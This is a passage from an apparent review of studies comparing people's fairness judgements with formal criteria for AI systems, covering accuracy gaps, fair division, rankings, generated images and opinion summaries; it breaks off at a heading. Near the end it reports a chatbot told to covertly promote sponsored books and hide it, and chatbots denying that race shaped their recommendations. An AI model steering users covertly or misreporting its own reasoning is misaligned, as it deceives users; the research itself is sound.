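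The students next calculated their chosen figure for each group, and all rated the same agency decisions from 1 to 7. Those who had picked accuracy, which differed by 5 points between the groups, gave an average rating of 4.2. Those who had picked the fourth figure, which differed by 23 points, gave an average of 2.5. A developer who reports only the figure with the smallest gap could therefore make a system look fairer without changing it. However, the students chose their own figures, so part of the difference in ratings may come from differences between the students who chose each one.

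### Keeping or closing a gap in accuracy

The figures that group fairness criteria compare, such as accuracy, can differ between groups even when a model treats everyone identically. Suppose 2% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. A program that always answers "no disease" is right 98% of the time for the first group and 90% for the second. When groups differ, a model that applies one standard to everyone has different error rates and accuracies for each group, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality.

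Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people allow for this. Their survey described a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In a typical question, participants read that a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, that one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and that there was three times as much data for Race A. They then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair).

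| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Parity at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Parity at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap kept | 88% | 78% |

The 28 questions covered every combination of seven statements about accuracy and four about the amount of data. When the separately trained models were equally accurate, people rated both parity options above the unequal one. When the question gave no accuracies, they rated parity at the higher level above both alternatives. But when the separate models' accuracies differed by ten points, people gave the highest average rating to the option that kept the gap.

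Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't equate fairness with parity. That evidence is strong when parity is set at the average, which would make the system worse for one group, but weak when it is set at the higher level. In three of the four accuracy pairings, the difference for the higher level reached only p < 0.1. If people had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten, and researchers usually require one in twenty.

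The preference is also hard to explain as a view about fairness. Moving from 88/78 to 88/88 gives Race B more accurate diagnoses without making Race A's less accurate, so even someone who thinks the gap is not unfair has no obvious reason to keep it. Some participants may have doubted that 88/88 was achievable. Others may have anchored on the accuracies at the top of the question and rated each system by how closely it matched them, an explanation that Tong and colleagues also raise. A survey that told people why the groups differ, without giving the two starting figures, would help to distinguish anchoring from a considered acceptance of the gap.

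The answers about training data fit the idea that people look for a cause. When the group with worse results also had less data, the shortage could explain the gap, and the ratings of the three options did not differ significantly. When that group had more data, a shortage could not be the reason, so it was more likely that the task was harder for them. In this case, people rated keeping the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. However, a significant result in only one of the two cases does not by itself show that the cases differ.

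The sample limits how far these results generalise. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish. Tong and colleagues excluded another 109, for reasons such as answering repeated questions inconsistently or finishing in under nine minutes, which left 85. They recruited through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, and 52 of the 85 rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5 or more out of 7. People with that training may be used to treating an accuracy gap as a fact about data, while patients might see it differently.

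### Base rates applied to one person

People are much less tolerant when someone applies a group statistic to an individual. The evidence comes from experiments by Cao and colleagues (2019), which Vitali and Banaji (2026) re-analysed and repeated with language models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. In one experiment, participants know that a man and a woman who work together at a hospital are a doctor and a nurse, but not who has which job. They estimate the chance that the man is the doctor, learn that one of the two recently performed surgery, and estimate again.

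Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two pieces of information. Suppose a participant starts with a 65% chance that the man is the doctor, and believes that 60% of doctors and 5% of nurses perform surgery. If the man operated, the chance that he is the doctor is

0.65 × 0.60 / (0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.05) = 96%

If the woman operated, the same calculation gives 87% for her, starting from 35%. The surgery is strong evidence in both cases, but a small difference remains because the starting figures differ. The 294 participants' judgements were close to what Bayes' rule implied for their own starting figures.

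Cao and colleagues also told participants about another person who had given the same kind of answer, that the man was more likely to be the surgeon. Participants judged this person unintelligent and immoral, and repeatedly used the word "sexist" in open comments. Vitali and Banaji found the same pattern in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025. Both models made estimates close to people's own but condemned the other person more strongly than people had.

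A person can consistently accept a system that is less accurate for one group, as in the hospital survey, and object to a guess that counts a particular woman's gender against her, as in the surgery experiments. It is harder to reconcile people's own estimates with how they judge someone else who makes the same estimate. They may have been judging that person's character, since participants know their own motives but have to guess at a stranger's.

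Under the test of facts and guesses described earlier, a model is fair only if it ignores group statistics when guessing about strangers. People condemn others for using group statistics this way but do it themselves. A researcher could therefore find that people agree or disagree with the test, depending on whether the survey asked them to make a guess or to judge someone else's.

### The share of women in generated pictures

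Researchers disagree about what proportions of different groups a model's outputs should show. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked a sample of 719 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, what mix of men and women they found appropriate. The study used images rather than text. A picture of ten people shows the whole mix at once, whereas someone reading stories about invented executives would have to count characters across many answers.

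Participants first estimated the real share of men or women in six social roles, with nine unrelated questions mixed in to hide the study's purpose. Each then saw eleven pictures of ten people in one of the roles, ranging from no women to all women, and chose the mix they thought was appropriate. The table groups these choices by how they compare with the participant's own estimate.

| Role (majority gender) | Average estimate of the majority's share | Chose their own estimate | Chose a smaller majority, parity or a reversal | Of these, exactly 50/50 | Chose a larger majority |
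|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (men) | 80% | 18% | 64% | 5% | 12% |
| Nurse (women) | 76% | 26% | 50% | 9% | 18% |
| Terrorist (men) | 85% | 24% | 39% | 3% | 32% |
| Kindergartner (women) | 79% | 30% | 32% | 3% | 33% |
| Thief (men) | 73% | 26% | 30% | 4% | 31% |
| Firefighter (men) | 82% | 32% | 28% | 4% | 37% |

(The rows omit the few participants who thought the genders were balanced or named the wrong majority.)

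Hardly anyone wanted a 50/50 split. For firefighters, thieves and kindergartners, the average preferred share did not differ significantly from the average estimate. Answers were similar for women and men, and for people with low and high scores on a scale of sexist attitudes. Richter and colleagues conclude that users want pictures to reflect reality as they perceive it.

That conclusion is too strong for chief executives. Nearly two thirds of participants chose a picture with more women than they believed there were, and on average the choices were 14 points closer to balance than the estimates. Richter and colleagues suggest that many participants who narrowly missed their own estimate were trying to match it but had forgotten it, because two thirds of those who kept the same majority but missed their estimate were off by only one person in ten. But forgetting would produce errors in both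 directions, and for executives the errors were mostly in one direction. Participants also moved towards balance for nurses, which meant adding men, so the shift isn't simply a wish to see more women. Many people seem to have wanted something between the world they perceive and an equal one, which none of the standard targets describes.

Fourteen percent of all participants wanted pictures showing only the majority gender, though they knew both men and women did the job. Richter and colleagues think these people had a typical example in mind rather than a sample of the profession. A user who asks for a picture of a firefighter may want the most recognisable kind.

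An answer that matches users' beliefs may also fail to match the facts. Participants thought that 20% of chief executives were women and on average wanted about 34%, which happens to be close to the 33% in the American workforce figures given earlier. Among the largest 500 companies, the share is nearer 10%, so anyone who wants answers to reflect reality must first decide which executives to count. The order of the questions may also have led more participants to choose the realistic picture, because they had all been estimating real proportions just before choosing.

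### Choosing the fairer of two rankings

Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings*, used paired comparisons instead of a rating scale, following a method from research on perception. They showed people two ranked lists of candidates side by side and asked which was fairer, with no option to say they were equally fair. Half the candidates in each list belonged to a yellow group and half to a purple one. The researchers varied the difference between the lists' scores on a fairness formula to find the smallest difference that people reliably noticed.

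They tested two formulas, each in lists of 20 and of 100. Attribute rank parity looks at every pair made up of one candidate from each group and counts how often each group's member ranks higher:

ARP = |share of mixed pairs won by group A − share won by group B|

The list A, B, A, B, A, B has nine mixed pairs. A ranks higher in six and B in three, so ARP is 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33. For the list A, A, A, B, B, B, ARP is 1, the maximum. The other formula, NDKL, compares the groups' shares in the top one, top two, top three and so on with their shares in the whole list. It gives the highest places the most weight, so imbalance counts for more near the top of the list than near the bottom.

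Each of the 224 participants judged 194 pairs of lists, all of one length and scored with one formula. They noticed smaller differences in ARP than in NDKL in most conditions, and smaller differences in long lists than in short ones. In lists of 100, when one list had a nearly fair score of 0.1, they could detect a gap of 0.07 in ARP but needed a gap of 0.21 in NDKL. For one pair of short lists with NDKL scores of 0.4 and 0.8, only 21% of participants picked the list with the fairer score, and almost 80% judged the other list fairer.

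Alkhathlan and colleagues conclude that ARP is closer to how people perceive fairness. Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. A step of 0.1 on one formula may not represent the same size of change in the list as a step of 0.1 on the other, so the thresholds are not directly comparable. Participants also completed 12 practice pairs before the main task and learned after each whether their answer was "correct" according to the formula they were about to be tested on, so the main task partly tested how well they had learned that formula. The disagreement over the short lists is more telling because it arose despite this training.

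People's comments suggest that many judged the colour pattern more than its consequences. They looked for evenly spread colours and avoided long blocks of one colour. One participant, who recalled ranking employees at Microsoft, checked the top and bottom of each list for clusters. Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) had asked 480 people to rate hypothetical scholarship decisions and found that they responded differently to explicit categories such as race, so this study used neutral colours. Using colours removes that influence, but it also removes the history that gives people a reason to care about group shares.

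### Sharing out goods

The criteria so far compare groups. Economists and computer scientists who study fair division compare individuals, and they begin with what each person wants. Let vᵢ(S) be the value that person i puts on a set of items S, and let Aᵢ be the items that i receives. A division of all the items M among n people is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every i and j

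It is proportional if all of them get at least an nth of the total value, as they themselves see it:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M) / n

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal divide a guitar, a bicycle, a lamp and a clock, which Ann values at 30, 25, 20 and 15. The total is 90, so her proportional share is 30. The figures in the table are Ann's valuations, and a division must also pass the same test under Ben's and Cal's own valuations.

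| Ann gets | Ben gets | Cal gets | Proportional for Ann | Envy-free for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and clock (35) | Guitar (30) | Bicycle (25) | Yes | Yes |
| Guitar (30) | Bicycle and lamp (45) | Clock (15) | Yes | No |
| Bicycle (25) | Guitar (30) | Lamp and clock (35) | No | No |

Envy-freeness is the stricter requirement. If no other share is worth more to Ann than her own, hers must be worth at least the average, which is a third of the total.

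Often no division meets either standard. If two people both want a single painting, one of them goes without. Theorists therefore use weaker versions. "Envy-free up to one good" allows Ann to envy Cal as long as removing one item from Cal's share would end the envy. In the last row, removing the lamp leaves Cal with a clock worth 15 to Ann, less than her bicycle, so the division passes. A division is "proportional up to one good" for Ann if one extra item would bring her up to her third. The maximin share is the most Ann could guarantee herself if she sorted everything into three piles and got the one she valued least. Her best sorting puts the guitar in one pile, the bicycle in another, and the lamp and clock in the third. This guarantees her 25, so the bicycle meets this standard as well.

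*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models judged the same cases. The human answers came from an earlier study in which 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, each imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. Each participant judged ten divisions, each of which met a particular standard. The models received the cases in the same order as the participants.

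People and models ranked the standards alike. Both were most likely to accept envy-free shares, then proportional ones, and neither made a significant distinction among the three weaker standards. But people accepted shares that met only a weaker standard about half the time, while most models did so far less often and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. This is the pattern described earlier, in which two judges agree on the order but disagree on the threshold. A model that negotiates for someone may therefore turn down a deal that the person would have taken.

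The wording of the question changed people's answers even more. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable. Others chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as a judgement that it was fair.

| Judged fair when the question was | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you find your share acceptable?" | 73% | 63% | 25% | 30% |
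| Keep your share or swap it? | 31% | 26% | 46% | 26% |

Willingness to swap is a poor measure of fairness, because someone can think a share fair and still swap it for one they like better. People would have looked about as strict as GPT-5.6 Terra if researchers had asked only about swaps, but much more lenient if they had asked only about acceptability. In their written reasoning, the three models that Han and colleagues examined also mostly checked for proportionality or envy when asked about acceptability, but calculated their own gain when offered a swap, unless the division was already envy-free.

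In one version, participants could see what everyone's share was worth to its owner. When a swap would have left both sides at least as well off, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it more than 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Neither envy-freeness nor proportionality accounts for this kind of generosity, since both depend only on whether each person's own share is good enough.

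People also disagreed with one another, and the models matched them best on very small and very large shares, where people agreed. Depending on the model, 55% to 67% of its answers matched those of the person it was paired with. The figure for GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, was 61%. A model that always gives the same answer to a case cannot match everyone when people are split on it. When Han and colleagues trained two smaller models on the human verdicts, one learned to repeat the most common answer without telling fair divisions from unfair ones, and the other became much less accurate on the swap questions.

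Models behave differently when they divide goods than when they judge a share. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro lists of what each person would value and asked them to allocate the goods fairly. They compared the results with those of an algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values. That algorithm avoids leaving anyone with nothing, because a single zero would make the whole product zero. It also always satisfies envy-freeness up to one good.

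The models' divisions instead tended towards the largest total value, reaching 92% to 94% of the highest possible total, against 86% for the algorithm. They averaged between 17% and 36% on a scale where 100% means fully meeting the relaxed envy standard. Maximising the total conflicts most with limiting envy when one person values everything more highly than the others do, because giving that person all the goods then produces the largest total. As such differences grew, the models' totals stayed high and their scores on the envy standard fell.

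Telling the models to satisfy the relaxed envy standard helped somewhat, but their scores still dropped in the hard cases. The drop disappeared for GPT-4o and Gemini when the prompt presented the task purely as a maths problem, without mentioning fairness or goods. Claude continued to favour the total. The word "fair" apparently triggered assumptions that conflicted with the stated definition, much as an instruction to "avoid bias" did in the tests of difference awareness. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which makes a task with many comparisons harder, and all three are now old. They came closer to the envy standard on real cases from a website that helps people divide goods than on artificial ones.

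Cookson and colleagues compared the models with algorithms, not with people, so their results don't show that anyone would find these divisions unfair. A family might well prefer to give the piano to the one sibling who plays. Together with the pirate study, though, the results suggest caution in assuming that a model has a single view of fairness. Models judging their own share applied a standard close to envy-freeness, while different, older models dividing goods among strangers produced divisions with a great deal of envy. The difference in role or the difference in models may explain this, and settling the question would require testing the same models on both tasks.

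### When a model splits the money

Fair-division criteria depend only on who gets what. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether people's judgements also depend on who decides. In their first experiment, 1,153 people from a representative British sample considered a game in which one player divides £10 and the other has to accept the result. They rated all eleven splits in whole pounds, from giving nothing to giving everything, on a four-step scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Half rated splits made by the player, and the rest rated splits made by a language model to which the player had delegated the decision.

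People rated the equal split as the most appropriate in both versions. It is also envy-free and proportional, so people's ratings agree with these criteria on the best division. But people rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model had made them, including the equal one. On a scale from −1 to 1, an even £5 scored 0.20 less from a model than from a person, a little under a third of one step. The reduction was larger for splits that favoured the player who had delegated than for generous ones. A criterion based only on the amounts can't explain the lower ratings, since the amounts were identical. People may object to the delegation itself, in which case the lower ratings would reflect a judgement of the procedure rather than the outcome.

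In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans considered a game in which one player makes an offer and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. They rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer. Rejecting a generous offer, £6 or more out of £10, seemed more acceptable when a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected the same pattern for stingy offers but found no reliable difference. When a model did the rejecting on someone's behalf, people rated its refusals about as appropriate as a person's.

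Both experiments measured perceived norms more than private opinions, because participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. Someone who saw nothing wrong with a model dividing the money, but expected most people to dislike it, had a better chance of the bonus if they gave it a low rating.

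## Studies in which people rate single answers for bias or fairness

People who rate a written answer usually see only the question and the answer, whereas the people who chose between fairness rules could see accuracies, shares or a whole division of goods. A low rating may reflect a stereotype, a missing viewpoint or just clumsy grammar, and the number alone doesn't show which. Summaries of opinions are especially useful because researchers can use the source texts as a standard of balance and compare readers' judgements with it.

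### Sentences ranked by gender bias

Hada and colleagues had raters compare 1,000 sentences in sets of four. Scores run from 0 (least biased) to 1 (most biased). The researchers generated the sentences by giving GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, short starting sentences and prompting it to turn them into biased ones. Some starting sentences were openly stereotyped, and others didn't mention gender. Because the prompts asked for bias, the collection doesn't show how often the model writes biased sentences without being asked to.

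| Sentence (paraphrased) | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone tells secrets to a sister who never judges | 0.02 |
| A man's skilled hands shape a vase | 0.08 |
| A man's room is dull and shows no taste | 0.10 |
| A woman is pleased with the shirt she has mended | 0.29 |
| Someone asks a girlfriend to decorate a dull room | 0.45 |
| A woman delays a trip by taking forever to get ready | 0.61 |
| A kind grandfather tells his grandsons that boys don't cry | 0.65 |
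| A man can't take up art without seeming weak or unmanly | 0.94 |
| Males are superior, and females are weak and emotional | 1.00 |

Hada and colleagues sorted the sentences into three bands by score. The 364 sentences in the lowest band were largely neutral. The 248 in the middle mostly mentioned gender without an open stereotype, and the 388 at the top mostly stated stereotypes or compared men with women. Phrases such as "women are" were typical of the top band, while "his wife" and "my husband" were typical of the middle one. The researchers conclude that people find statements about whole groups more biased than statements about individuals.

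The raters also seem to have scored sentences for mentioning a stereotype, whether or not they endorsed it. The sentence from the man who can't take up art scored 0.94, even though he is describing a prejudice that holds him back. A model that explained sexism to a user might score badly on such a scale.

The instructions defined gender bias as "systematic, unequal treatment based on one's gender" and encouraged raters to trust their instincts. A single sentence can't show systematic treatment, so the raters must have judged something narrower, probably whether the sentence expressed a stereotype. The sentences about the vase and the mended shirt both got low bias scores. If a model always described men making pottery and women mending clothes, each sentence would still get a low score, but the collection would fail a representational fairness criterion.

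The scores were highly repeatable (0.86 on the split-half measure described earlier), partly because the sentences ranged from harmless to crude. Ordinary chatbot answers differ much less, so rankings of them would probably be less stable. In the paper's subtitle, "normative ratings" means scores that record what is typical among these raters, which is different from a normative criterion.

The raters' bias scores differed from measures of rudeness, correlating at only 0.14 with an automatic measure of profanity and at 0.44 with a measure of attacks on identity. GPT-4's scores, given after it saw eight scored examples, correlated with the raters' at 0.81. GPT-4 was less reliable on sentences that only implied a stereotype. It gave 0.25 to the sentence about the woman who delayed the trip, which the raters scored 0.61, and 0.38 to the one about the man with the dull room, which they scored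 0.10.

### Answers rewritten to remove harm

IBM researchers built a small model called a mitigator. Given a question, another model's answer and a named risk, such as social bias, it rewrites the answer to remove that risk. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested the rewritten answers on 57 IBM employees.

Participants first rated six rewritten answers without seeing the originals, three for fairness and three for relevance. They then saw these answers beside the originals, along with six new pairs, three for faithfulness (keeping the original meaning) and three for competence (removing the harm). They chose the better answer in each pair, making 684 choices in all.

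| Quality judged | Chose the rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 88% |
| Competence | 66% |
| Relevance | 63% |
| Faithfulness | 51% |

Each quality had its own three questions, so the drop from 88% to 51% may come from the questions and isn't clear evidence that rewriting made answers fairer with some loss of meaning. Within competence alone, the share choosing the rewrite ranged from 98% on a question about moral values to 9% on one about national flags. The rewritten answer about flags discussed how employees could cover for one another at lunchtime, which had nothing to do with the question.

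The faithfulness result is also odd because an original answer is perfectly faithful to itself, so anyone who applied the definition literally would never have chosen the rewrite. Some participants told the researchers that they had trouble separating faithfulness from relevance. They were probably choosing the answer they liked better, and the same may be true of some of the "fairness" choices.

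The three fairness questions were also a narrow test. The original answers were that readers would judge a writer by unflattering clothes, that nobody else should decide whom a user marries but the user would make a terrible partner anyway, and that children have no self-control around unhealthy food. None concerned race, religion or gender, and the marriage answer was more an insult than an unequal judgement. The 88% shows that people dislike sneering answers, but it is weak evidence of how they would judge a polite answer that disadvantaged a group.

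The researchers defined fairness for participants as judgement free from "favoritism, discrimination, self-interest, or prejudice", so the choices don't show what participants would have called unfair without that definition. Employees may also judge a tool more favourably because their own company built it.

#### The effect of seeing the original

Participants scored the rewritten answers for fairness and relevance twice, before and after they saw the originals. Most scores stayed about the same, but those that changed tended to fall, and the fall was statistically significant. This is surprising, since an insulting original might be expected to make a bland rewrite look fairer. Candello and colleagues suggest that seeing the original made people think more critically. It may also have helped them notice what the rewriting had lost, such as a direct reply. However, everyone rated the rewritten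 answer alone first, so a second reading might have lowered the scores even without the original. A control group that rated the rewritten answer twice without seeing the original could test this.

People whose first language was not English were less likely to choose the rewritten answer when judging fairness, especially for the marriage question. The study reports that their probability of choosing it was 85% lower than that of native speakers, which can't be right, because the overall figure could then be at most 64%. If the 85% refers to odds, which the study uses elsewhere, native speakers chose the rewrite about 96% of the time and the others about 77%, so both groups strongly preferred it. First language made no significant difference when all four qualities were taken together.

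#### Grammar, tone and relevance

The participants' written comments, and interviews with 17 of them, suggest that writing style also influenced the ratings. Typing and punctuation errors made answers seem less credible, and the researchers report that they affected judgements of fairness as well. Sarcasm, slang, personal anecdotes and first-person sentences also made answers seem less fair. Several participants thought a model that talked like a person was giving an opinion.

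Participants often put relevance before fairness. One said, "If it isn't relevant, fairness doesn't help." Some rewritten answers removed a rude remark by avoiding the question. When the question was which of two Californian universities had more prestige, the original answer named one and mocked graduates of the other, while the rewrite said that both were good and began discussing location. Participants tended to prefer an imperfect answer that addressed the question to a safe one that didn't. Many wanted the mitigator to remove only the harmful words.

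These accounts are plausible, but nobody varied grammar or tone separately. The small mitigator wrote badly, so the least harmful answers often had the worst grammar. In one case, a Muslim man said a friend had not let him join a house party. The original answer expressed sympathy, and the rewrite was nearly unreadable. A rater who preferred the original could have been reacting to its sympathy, its fluency or both.

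None of the formal criteria covers spelling or sarcasm. Courtesy is part of interpersonal justice, the respect shown to a person, so a complaint about tone can be a complaint about fairness in that sense. Evasion is harder to classify because a rater who sees one evasive answer can't tell whether the model dodges everyone's questions, which is unhelpful but not unequal, or only one group's, which fails the loose counterfactual test.

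Removing an article's slant can conflict with faithfulness, even in a well-written summary. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined the summary feature built into web browsers. About 31% of ideologically biased articles got a neutral summary, while only 2.6% of neutral articles got a biased one. Someone who reads only the neutral summary has no reason to complain, but a reader who wants to know how one-sided a columnist was would get the wrong impression unless they read the column itself.

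### Summaries that can be checked against their sources

When a model summarises many people's opinions, the source texts show how common each view was. The usual criterion, proportional representation, applies demographic parity to text by requiring each group's share of the summary to match its share of the sources.

Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Whom?*, made one of the first comparisons between this criterion and readers' verdicts, using summaries of tweets. The summaries came from an algorithm that selects existing tweets, not from a language model, so the researchers could set the balance exactly. They made 15-tweet summaries from two sets of 50 tweets. The first set was about the 2016 American election, with about a third of the tweets favouring each party and a third favouring neither, and its summaries ranged from entirely one-sided to even. The second set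 was about the MeToo movement, with half the tweets by men and half by women, and its summaries ranged from no tweets by men to 14 out of 15.

Six annotators aged 18 to 30, who knew both subjects, read the tweets and listed every distinct opinion. They then labelled each summary on a four-step scale from very fair to very unfair, without being told who had written the tweets. For the election, most called the balanced summaries very fair and the unbalanced ones very unfair. For MeToo, their labels did not correlate with the balance between men and women.

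The annotators' stated reasons help to explain the difference. For the election, they said they had considered both political groups and opinions, and a tweet praising a candidate usually reveals its author's side. For MeToo, they mostly considered whether the summary covered the range of opinions. The text seldom revealed its author's gender, so they could seldom have applied the gender criterion. Telling them the authors' gender would show whether they left it out because they lacked the information or because they thought it irrelevant.

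Shandilya and colleagues then built a measure from opinions instead of groups. Annotators marked how well a summary represented each opinion, and the researchers measured how unequal those marks were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The correlation between this inequality and the share of annotators who called a summary very unfair was between 0.74 and 0.94. But the same six people had first listed the opinions and then supplied both the marks and the fairness judgements, so the high correlation may partly reflect their own consistency.

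#### Two criteria for a balanced summary

Covering opinions and matching group shares can require different summaries, because people on one side may repeat one another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, therefore proposed a criterion called equal coverage. Let cₖ be the chance that a random review from group k supports a random sentence in the summary, c the same chance for all reviews together, and K the number of groups:

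Equal coverage score = (1/K) Σ |c − cₖ|

A score of 0 means the summary covers every group equally well. Suppose a hotel has six positive reviews, which all praise the view and the breakfast, and three negative ones, one about noise, one about dirt and one about rude staff. Each sentence of the summary makes one point.

| Summary | Positive sentences (67% of reviews are positive) | Coverage of positive reviews | Coverage of negative reviews | Equal coverage score |
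|---|---|---|---|---|
| View, breakfast, noise | 67% | 67% | 11% | 0.28 |
| View, noise, dirt, staff | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The first summary satisfies proportional representation but leaves out two of the three complaints. The second satisfies equal coverage but includes three complaints and only one compliment for a hotel that two thirds of its guests liked. Many readers would find that unfair too. A phrase such as "most guests liked the view" could help, and Li and colleagues note that language models can write such phrases, but neither score fully counts them.

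The researchers tested which criterion better fits readers' views, using 25 GPT-3.5 summaries of product reviews for which the two criteria gave different results. Three online workers read the eight reviews behind each summary, identified the unique opinions, and labelled the summary as fair, leaning negative or leaning positive. Their verdicts were closer to equal coverage in 17 cases and to proportional representation in eight. Agreement beyond chance was moderate (kappa = 0.42).

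Li and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but if each choice were made by coin flip, equal coverage would still win at least 17 times in 25 about 5% of the time. The instructions also gave equal coverage an advantage, because raters who have just identified the unique opinions will look for each one in the summary and will be less likely to count how many customers held it.

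#### Raters who apply a criterion

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, used a similar procedure to study pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its parameters. They compared product-review summaries written by versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, each with 30% of its parameters removed by one of five methods. Annotators listed the positive and negative opinions in the reviews, then chose which of two summaries better preserved the original mix. Three people judged each of 100 pairs. Their agreement (kappa) on an initial 20 pairs was 0.555.

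The researchers turned the majority choices into Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. Every method started at 1,400. The researchers' own method finished highest, at 1,451, and the weakest finished at 1,350. With that gap, the best method would be expected to win about 64% of its comparisons with the worst.

In this setting, the new method did better than Wanda, an established method, on all four automatic measures of balance and also had a higher Elo rating from human readers. However, the researchers chose this setting for the human test because the automatic measures had already improved there. With 40% of the parameters removed, the new method did worse than Wanda on two of the four measures, and readers did not rate those summaries.

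The annotators were told what to look for, so the result shows that people can apply a criterion of balance reasonably consistently, but not that they would choose it. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) guides its raters even more closely. It has them check which opinions from a software-extracted list each summary mentions, and tells them to ignore coherence and factual accuracy when judging fairness. The IBM results help explain why researchers add such instructions, but users get none and rarely read the sources.

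#### Neutral summaries that leave people out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a much larger study, of summaries meant to inform public policy. About 4,500 Americans each wrote their opinion on one of ten questions and then read a language model's summary of other people's opinions. They rated the summary from 1 to 5 on neutrality, informativeness, suitability for policy decisions, and how well it represented their own view. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to compare 18 language models.

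The language models' predicted neutrality scores differed by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their scores on the other three qualities differed by 0.05 to 0.1. But the models did not represent everyone equally well. On tariffs, representation scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them than for everyone else. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

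The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. These scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower, while groups drawn at random differed by no more than 0.002. Fewer than one in ten of the people in the two minorities belonged to both. One person who was unsure about tariffs felt in the minority, although many others had written similar opinions. Another thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and didn't realise how rare that argument was. People's sense of being in a minority is therefore a poor guide to whose views a summary is likely to miss.

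The gaps are small, and they come from predicted scores. The prediction model ranked five language models in nearly the same order as people did for neutrality (a rank correlation of 0.90), but less closely for representation (0.60), which the minority result depends on. The study still suggests that it is better to ask raters whether a summary of 300 opinions includes their own, which everyone can judge, than whether it is balanced, which few can.

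### Insults, omissions and unequal rates

Readers readily notice insults and open stereotypes because these appear in the text, but whether they notice an omission depends on what they already know or have just read. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) wrote answers to search questions by hand and deliberately included flaws. Some answers covered only one viewpoint, and others named several but developed just one. Online workers, who saw a single version of each answer, noticed missing or unbalanced viewpoints more easily than factual errors, which they mostly failed to recognise. Their satisfaction also depended more on the range of viewpoints than on accuracy.

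Readers can sometimes see that an answer is one-sided without reading its sources, for example when it mentions a debate and then argues one side. But Łajewska and colleagues deliberately made the flaws in their study easy to find, and they expect real ones to be much harder to spot.

Bias is even harder for people to detect when a model has been told to promote something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote these books, 61% of its users picked one, compared with 22% of search engine users. Only 22% of the chatbot's users reported any bias, and this fell to 15% when the researchers also told the chatbot to hide the promotion.

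This bias was commercial steering rather than unequal treatment of groups, but readers face a similar difficulty with both. Each recommendation was reasonable on its own, and readers couldn't see the books the chatbot had passed over. Those who suspected bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting, so the main problem was noticing the bias at all.

Asking a model whether its answer was biased is not a reliable way to detect bias. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) found that chatbots' recommendations, such as which universities to consider, shifted with the user's stated race. For non-white users, the shift was significant even among answers where the model denied that race had played a part.

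Someone who reads a single answer can't tell whether a model favours one side more often than the other. Researchers can work this out from many ratings, but only if raters record which side each answer favours. Suppose two models each write ten summaries of reviews, all equally lopsided. The first model favours negative reviews in all ten, while the second favours negative reviews in five and positive reviews in five. If raters score only how fair each summary is, both models get the same average. If they also record which way it leans, as the workers did for Li and colleagues, the ratings show that the first model consistently favours negative reviews and the second has no overall lean.

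Li and colleagues built this into a measure called coverage parity, which keeps the direction of each imbalance when averaging, so opposite imbalances cancel out. Most of the 13 models they tested gave negative product reviews too much weight. All 13 over-represented left-leaning authors when summarising tweets, while most over-represented right-leaning articles when summarising news. A reader of one such summary could have judged it unbalanced, but could not have known that the next would probably lean the same way.

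## Comparing the answers given to different users

The most direct way to compare people's judgements with counterfactual fairness, in its loose sense, is to show raters a model's answers to the same request from users of different groups and ask whether the difference is unfair. Because a computer can produce millions of such pairs, most of these studies use a model to do most of the rating and people to check the model's ratings.

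### Swapping names in ChatGPT

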